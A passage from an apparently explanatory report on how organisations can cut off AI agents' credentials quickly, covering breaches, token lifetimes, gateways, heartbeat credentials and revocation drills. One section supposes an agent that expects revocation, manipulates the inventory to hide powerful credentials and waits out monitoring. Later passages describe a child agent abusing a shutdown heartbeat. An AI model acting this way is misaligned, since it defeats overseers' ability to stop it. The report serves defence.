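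This estimate assumes that the two searches miss credentials independently. Often the same credentials are hard for both searches to find, such as a key that an employee pasted into an agent's settings and never recorded. The true number missing is then higher than the estimate.

### An agent that expects revocation

After an ordinary theft or mistake, chance largely determines which credentials responders miss. Suppose ten of the fleet's 3,000 credentials can create new ones. If responders miss 15 at random, the chance that they miss any of those ten is only about 5%.

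An agent that expected revocation could change those odds by influencing which credentials exist and what responders know about them. If it helped compile the inventory, the ten most powerful credentials could all be among the 15 missing ones. Responders would still report a 99.5% success rate, but the agent could use the remaining credentials to regain much of its access.

Responders would have less reason to trust some evidence that is useful after an ordinary theft. An agent might be saving a credential that it hasn't used recently. Cloudflare staff wrongly assumed that some credentials were unused even though nobody had deceived them. A period without incidents might only mean that the agent was waiting for people to stop watching. Refusals of the responders' own test requests are better evidence because they don't depend on what the agent chooses to do, and a service that permanently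 refuses the retired grant also blocks later attempts to use it.

The intruders who breached Cloudflare read internal tickets about replacing secrets and about the company's response to the Okta theft. An agent with access to such tickets could learn where responders were looking. Agents in many organizations that ran on the same model might also react in similar ways, so responders could miss the same kind of credential in all of them.

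It isn't known how likely a current model is to plan for revocation in this way. The safeguards are worthwhile even if the risk is small, because they also help against human intruders. Responders should compile the inventory from issuers' records and from logs that the agent can't change, and investigate any credential created shortly before the cutoff. They should also revoke credentials that seem unused. If the agent could have altered a service's records, responders should leave the result for that service as "indeterminate" until someone has checked it by other means.

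## Preparing agents so that their access can be cut quickly

Responders have so much to search for and check largely because agents hold long-lived credentials that work from anywhere. Before an emergency, an organization can change this by shortening the life of its agents' tokens, tying the tokens to a cryptographic key, keeping the credentials in a gateway, or making them depend on a regular signal from another system. These designs differ in how fast they end access, what access remains, and how often they stop legitimate work by mistake.

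### Short-lived tokens

If the mail providers shorten the lifetime of the fleet's access tokens from an hour to five minutes, each agent can send at most 600 requests after a revocation instead of 7,200, and the fleet at most 600,000 instead of 7.2 million. These limits hold only if someone has also revoked the refresh token.

Shorter lifetimes mean more renewals. If the renewals come at even intervals, 1,000 tokens with a lifetime of *T* seconds need 1,000 / *T* of them a second:

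- five minutes: 1,000 / 300, or about 3.3 a second;
- one hour: 1,000 / 3,600, or about 0.28 a second.

A large issuer can easily handle three renewals a second. But if the agents restart together after an outage, all 1,000 tokens will need renewing at the same moment, and again every five minutes. The agents' software can avoid this by renewing at slightly random times. The bigger drawback is that the agents can work for only a few minutes without the issuer.

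Web certificates offer some evidence of how much short lifetimes matter when people neglect revocation. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) examines certificates that stayed valid after their domain registrations had lapsed. Owners almost never revoked them, so nearly all stayed valid until they expired. In the few cases where someone did revoke a certificate, this cut its remaining life by a median of 82 days, or 92%. But software renews agents' tokens automatically, so a short lifetime doesn't protect an organization where nobody responds to an emergency, unless the vendor or issuer stops the renewals.

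South suggests replacing fixed API keys with SPIFFE, a standard that automatically gives programs short-lived identity documents. SPIFFE relies on control of the computers where the programs run. The wholesale company could use it on its own servers, but an outside mail provider can't verify what runs there.

### Tokens tied to a key

An OAuth extension called DPoP ties a token to a private key. The agent's software has to prove with each request that it holds the key, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. This would have helped in the Drift theft if the services had required the proof and Drift had kept the private keys where the intruder couldn't reach them.

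*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping the agent's key in secure hardware, which signs requests without revealing it. Each signature carries a counter, and if the counter doesn't increase, the service assumes someone has cloned the credential and revokes it. When the identity provider ends the agent's access, a Shared Signals message prompts the authenticator to destroy the key. Unexpired tokens then become useless because nobody can produce the signatures they need. But until the message arrives, an intruder who controls the agent's computer may be able to have the hardware sign requests.

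Tying a token to an agent's key does little to stop a misbehaving agent, because the agent is authorized to use that key. Preventing the agent from copying its credentials helps more. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes a wallet, a separate program that holds the credentials and signs for the agent. The language model never sees the keys, so a malicious email can't trick it into revealing them. The wallet returns the same message for every refusal, which keeps the agent from working out the wallet's rules by trial and error.

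Subramanian and Sengupta also describe a trade-off between making tokens easy to revoke and checking them without delay. If a service can check a token entirely offline, revoking it is "extremely hard or even impossible," so they would usually accept the delay of an online check. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, an Internet-Draft from July 2026, proposes combining tokens tied to a key with a wrapper that hides OAuth tokens from agents. It notes that no current specification defines how these parts fit together, so companies have to combine them on their own.

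### Credentials kept in a gateway

A gateway between agents and services accepts a token from the agent, adds the real credential, and forwards the request. South recommends this for older services, because the gateway can swap a modern agent token for the API key they require. At the wholesale company, staff could then block the agent at the gateway without disabling the database key for other programs. This works only if the agent has no other route to the database.

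*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway that must apply revocations immediately at every endpoint. By default, an agent's changes to data become drafts that a person has to approve, which limits the damage the agent can do before anyone notices a problem. Immediate revocation is a requirement of the specification, not a measured result, and a gateway that runs on many servers has the same delays in copying a revocation to all of them as any large service.

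*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a broker that creates a new credential for each action it approves and checks for revocations every five seconds. The measured time from a revocation until the broker refused all requests was 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 seconds at most. The invented fleet could send about 10,400 requests in 5.2 seconds. The broker added about 28 milliseconds to an action in Kubernetes, a system for running programs on many computers, and 137 milliseconds to one on Amazon's cloud. An agent that sends a request every half second could tolerate either delay.

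When there are many gateways, some revocation notices will not arrive. Liu and colleagues showed in gateway experiments that even an acknowledged notice may never take effect. They also simulated 1,000 gateways with a fifth of the notices suppressed. Sending notices directly and separately repairing the missed ones let through about 0.9 outdated requests per gateway, compared with 50.5 when gateways periodically read a shared log. With half the notices suppressed, the repairs still worked but took 9.5 messages per gateway, above the limit of 8.1 that the researchers had set beforehand.

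### How heartbeat credentials work

All these designs need some message or renewal decision to reach the right place. With heartbeat credentials, access ends unless a signal keeps arriving. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, describes a version for groups in which a parent agent starts other agents, its children:

1. The parent derives a private key for each child and gives the child a credential linked to the parent's heartbeat key.
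2. At regular intervals, the parent signs a heartbeat, a short message with the number of the current interval.
3. When a child wants access, the service sends it a random challenge. The child signs the challenge together with its latest heartbeat.
4. The service checks that the heartbeat is recent, that the right parent signed it and that the child signed the challenge.
5. To revoke access, the operator stops the parent. The last heartbeat grows old, and services refuse the children.

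The service needs only its own clock and a saved copy of the parent's public key, so it can enforce the revocation even when it can't reach the issuer.

The longest that a child can keep access after its parent stops is

*W* + *h* + *e*,

where *W* is the maximum age of a heartbeat, *h* is the interval between heartbeats and *e* is the clock error. Suppose these are 30, 10 and 1 seconds. The parent signs a heartbeat at 10:00:00, and the operator stops it a moment later. Services count age in whole intervals, so they accept the heartbeat during the interval in which the parent signed it and for three more. The first interval contributes *h* and the other three contribute *W*, which takes the child to 10:00:40. If the service's clock is a second slow, the child keeps access until 10:00:41.

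In 41 seconds, each agent in the fleet could send 82 requests, and the whole fleet could send 82,000. The 41 seconds do not include the time people take to notice the problem and stop the parent.

The calculation assumes that nobody can steal the parent's heartbeat key. A thief who had it could sign heartbeats indefinitely, and someone would have to tell services to stop trusting the key. Deochake therefore assumes that secure hardware protects it. Because he derives this key from the parent's identity key, the hardware has to protect both. Even then, an intruder who controls the parent's software could probably keep requesting signatures until someone stops the parent. If the parent is a misbehaving AI agent, stopping it may be difficult. A simple program on a computer that the agents can't reach would be a safer source of heartbeats.

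The limit also depends on accurate clocks. If a service's clock is 30 seconds slow, the limit rises to 70 seconds. If the clock is fast, heartbeats look older than they are, and legitimate agents lose access early. Deochake does not claim that the guarantee holds when the error exceeds 30 seconds.

In this design, a parent cuts off one child by no longer sending it heartbeats, but all the children receive the same heartbeat, so another child could pass it on. Deochake also suggests OAuth tokens that last 24 hours, because the heartbeats control access, but a service that skipped the heartbeat check would accept such a token until it expired.

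The published algorithm does not check for heartbeats dated in the future, although Deochake reports that they were rejected in his tests. The omission could be serious because a parent can also announce a shutdown by sending a heartbeat with the highest possible interval number. Without the check, a disobedient child might be able to use that announcement as a heartbeat that never expires.

Deochake's design also gives each child only one parent, so a shared agent can't keep working on another agent's authority. The *VERA* rule of Liu and colleagues would allow this.

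### What the heartbeat tests found

With the settings in the example and no clock error, access lasted 39.2 seconds, just inside the 40-second limit. Deochake describes this as a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, based on a one-hour token that stays valid until it expires. Compared with a five-minute token, the improvement would be 7.5-fold.

He also ran the protocol with agents that used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model. After he stopped the parent, five workers made 48 more tool calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. With ordinary tokens, they made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds and could have gone on for almost an hour. In another test, a malicious instruction led an agent to ignore authentication errors. The agent kept trying, but all ten later attempts failed. The heartbeat checks made the agents' ordinary tasks take 0.71% longer.

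Two of Deochake's figures don't match his claims. In a test with three levels of agents, the lowest level lost access after 8.16 seconds, which he counted as a pass even though the limit was 8 seconds. Measurement delay may explain the excess. In a theft test, the thief lost access after 13.2 seconds. Deochake calls this a 295-fold reduction from one hour, but it is about 273-fold.

Lost heartbeats also cause mistaken refusals. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats went missing, services refused 0.15% of legitimate attempts. Sending the heartbeats for three intervals in advance cut this to 0.01%. However, a child could then hold valid heartbeats for another 30 seconds, which raises the limit in the example from 41 to 71 seconds, although Deochake says such measures don't weaken safety. The operator could avoid the extra time by replacing the heartbeat key, but services would then have to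 receive a message about the replacement.

Deochake tested the protocol on one workstation and over simulated networks. The tests support his arithmetic, but they are weaker evidence of how the protocol would perform across 1,000 organizations.

| Design | Longest access after revocation | What may survive | Effect on availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute tokens | Five minutes, if the issuer refuses renewal | API keys and other credentials that don't expire | An issuer outage stops every agent within five minutes |
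| Tokens tied to a key | Same as for an ordinary token, unless the key is destroyed | Access for anyone who can still use the key | An agent stops if its key or hardware fails |
| Gateway | About five seconds in one test | Credentials that work without the gateway | A gateway outage stops every agent behind it |
| Heartbeats | 41 seconds in the example | Access to services that don't check heartbeats | Agents stop about 40 seconds after heartbeats stop arriving |

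### When the issuer fails

Suppose one issuer serves the whole fleet and breaks down. If the agents hold five-minute tokens whose ages are evenly spread, a fifth of the agents lose access within a minute and all of them within five. With one-hour tokens, only about 8% lose access in the first five minutes.

Services that check tokens with the issuer on every request have to choose what to do when the issuer doesn't answer. If they allow requests, a revoked agent keeps its access for as long as the outage lasts, and an attacker can prolong the outage by blocking the connection to the issuer. If they refuse requests, an attacker can stop every legitimate agent by blocking that connection.

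The *Sovereign Execution Broker* lost contact with the revocation service in 1,000 tests, and in all of them it refused requests once its saved information had expired. Deochake favors refusing requests when an agent could do irreversible harm. Zhu and Wang would deny an action, or keep the agent's authority in quarantine, until current evidence is available.

In the earlier example, a day without agents costs the fleet $2 million, so refusing requests during a half-hour outage costs about $42,000. If a dangerous agent could cause a further $200 million in losses during the outage, refusing is worthwhile when the chance of that exceeds about 0.02%. That is a low threshold, but a service cut off from the issuer can't distinguish an ordinary breakdown from an emergency in which people are trying to revoke access.

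Setting the rule by type of action is therefore better. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a maximum age for each piece of status information, based partly on the risk of the transaction. The wholesale company could let its agent read the price list using status information an hour old, but require a new status check before the agent exports customer records. A hospital could let its agent display the operating schedule during an outage while staff make any changes themselves.

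A backup issuer reduces the number of outages, but it also has to receive every revocation. If staff start it from yesterday's data, it may accept tokens revoked this morning.

### The gateway as a target for thieves

A gateway for the whole fleet would hold 3,000 credentials in one place, and the Drift and OpenCode break-ins show that attackers target such stores. Shutting down the gateway would cut off the fleet's agents at a single point, provided they never had the credentials themselves, but it would not stop a thief who had already copied the credentials.

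OpenPort stores only a hash of each agent's key, which lets the gateway check the key but doesn't reveal it to someone who copies the database. The gateway can't store only hashes of the credentials it presents to services, because it needs the originals.

The vendor can encrypt each customer's credentials with a separate key. A thief who copied the database and obtained one key would then get three credentials instead of 3,000. A customer that controls its own key can also withdraw it to lock its credentials without the vendor's help. Separate keys protect much better against a stolen backup than against an intruder who stays inside the running gateway. The gateway has to decrypt credentials to use them, and because the fleet's agents work day and night, the intruder could collect most of the credentials as the agents used them.

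Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with stolen credentials. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a broker that provides a credential for a single task, within a fixed limit on what the application may do. This leaves fewer useful credentials to steal, but a thief may then try to take over the broker itself, so the issuer should enforce the limit as well as the broker. Where a service allows it, a customer can also restrict a credential to requests from the gateway's network addresses, so that a thief would have to go through the gateway, where a cutoff would block them.

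The remaining problem is who can cut off and restore an agent's access. Zhu and colleagues say that OpenPort can't guarantee safety against a malicious administrator who controls both the gateway and its administration system. Customers should therefore be able to revoke credentials directly at the issuers, and the vendor should not be able to restore access alone. Letting more people stop an agent makes mistaken stops more likely, but this is acceptable if they can only suspend the agent and a second person can quickly approve its return.

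With these protections, a gateway is still an improvement for a company whose keys would otherwise be scattered through agents' settings. The case for one gateway shared by 1,000 companies is weaker. If each company had its own, a break-in at one would expose three credentials. The vendor could still send a suspension notice to every gateway, but all 1,000 would have to receive it and act on it.

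### A revocation drill

Organizations can check their preparations by revoking live credentials. Revoking test credentials may give misleading results, because no real work depends on them and they may use different servers. The vendor could agree with 30 customers to revoke one credential each, including some API keys and service account keys. The organizers should pick the credentials from services' records of recent requests instead of from the inventory, because a drill based on the inventory can't reveal credentials missing from it.

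Each customer needs to arrange cover for the agent's work during a drill, but the drill's exact time should stay out of any mailbox or calendar the agent can read. Some drills should take place at night or on a weekend.

The organizers should time each stage separately. Suppose the order goes out at 10:00, an administrator answers at 10:12 and the issuer records the revocation at 10:15. A copied credential last works at 10:31, and the agent resumes work with a new credential at 11:05. The human delay is then 15 minutes, the revocation window is 16 minutes and restoration takes 34 minutes. An organization that stopped timing when the issuer reported success would leave out 16 of the 31 minutes before access ended.

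Liu and colleagues show how much it matters what counts as a complete revocation. Only one of their eight test cases was complete. Accepting a stored notice as proof wrongly passed the other seven, and accepting receipts from every gateway wrongly passed five. Their full test, which also required evidence that no forbidden action had taken effect, classified all eight correctly. The researchers designed the cases themselves, but a drill can use the same test.

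The organizers should make one part of the drill fail on purpose. They could block the connection to one gateway and see whether anyone notices that the gateway still accepts the credential. Sending notices through a second channel may not be enough to repair the fault. Liu and colleagues found that a receiver could fetch notices still waiting for it, but not one it had already acknowledged and then failed to pass on.

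After the cutoff, staff should run the checks for surviving credentials and unfinished work to find any access the agent still has, then restore service. Surapani and colleagues recommend giving each agent a permanent identity record with narrow, short-lived permissions. If staff suspend the agent but keep this record, they can bring it back with new credentials instead of registering it again.

If all 30 revocations in a sample work, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that fewer than 0.5% fail, the organizers would need about 600 successes in a row. Regular small drills can build up that evidence, though a change to the gateway or the issuer makes the older results less useful.

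### What to demand from an agent vendor

A promise of instant revocation tells a customer very little. Before giving an agent access to important systems, a deploying organization should ask the vendor for the following:

- for each type of credential, the longest measured time from the order to the last accepted request, tested from several regions;
- a list of every credential that the vendor holds for the customer, and the time it took to produce;
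- a test in which someone copies the agent's token to another computer and tries to use it;
- the number of customers whose credentials an intruder could read after taking over one server or one administrator account;
- a demonstration that the customer can cut off the agent without the vendor's help, and that the vendor can't reconnect it alone;
- a record of which actions services allowed and refused while the issuer was down;
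- the time it took to restore the agent with new credentials;
- every failure in the latest drill, including access that staff found only afterward.

The contract should let the customer see the logs as well as the vendor's summary, and repeat the drill. A small company like the wholesaler may have too little bargaining power to get these terms. It could join other customers in paying for one independent test, or at least revoke its own agent's three credentials on a quiet afternoon and see what still works.
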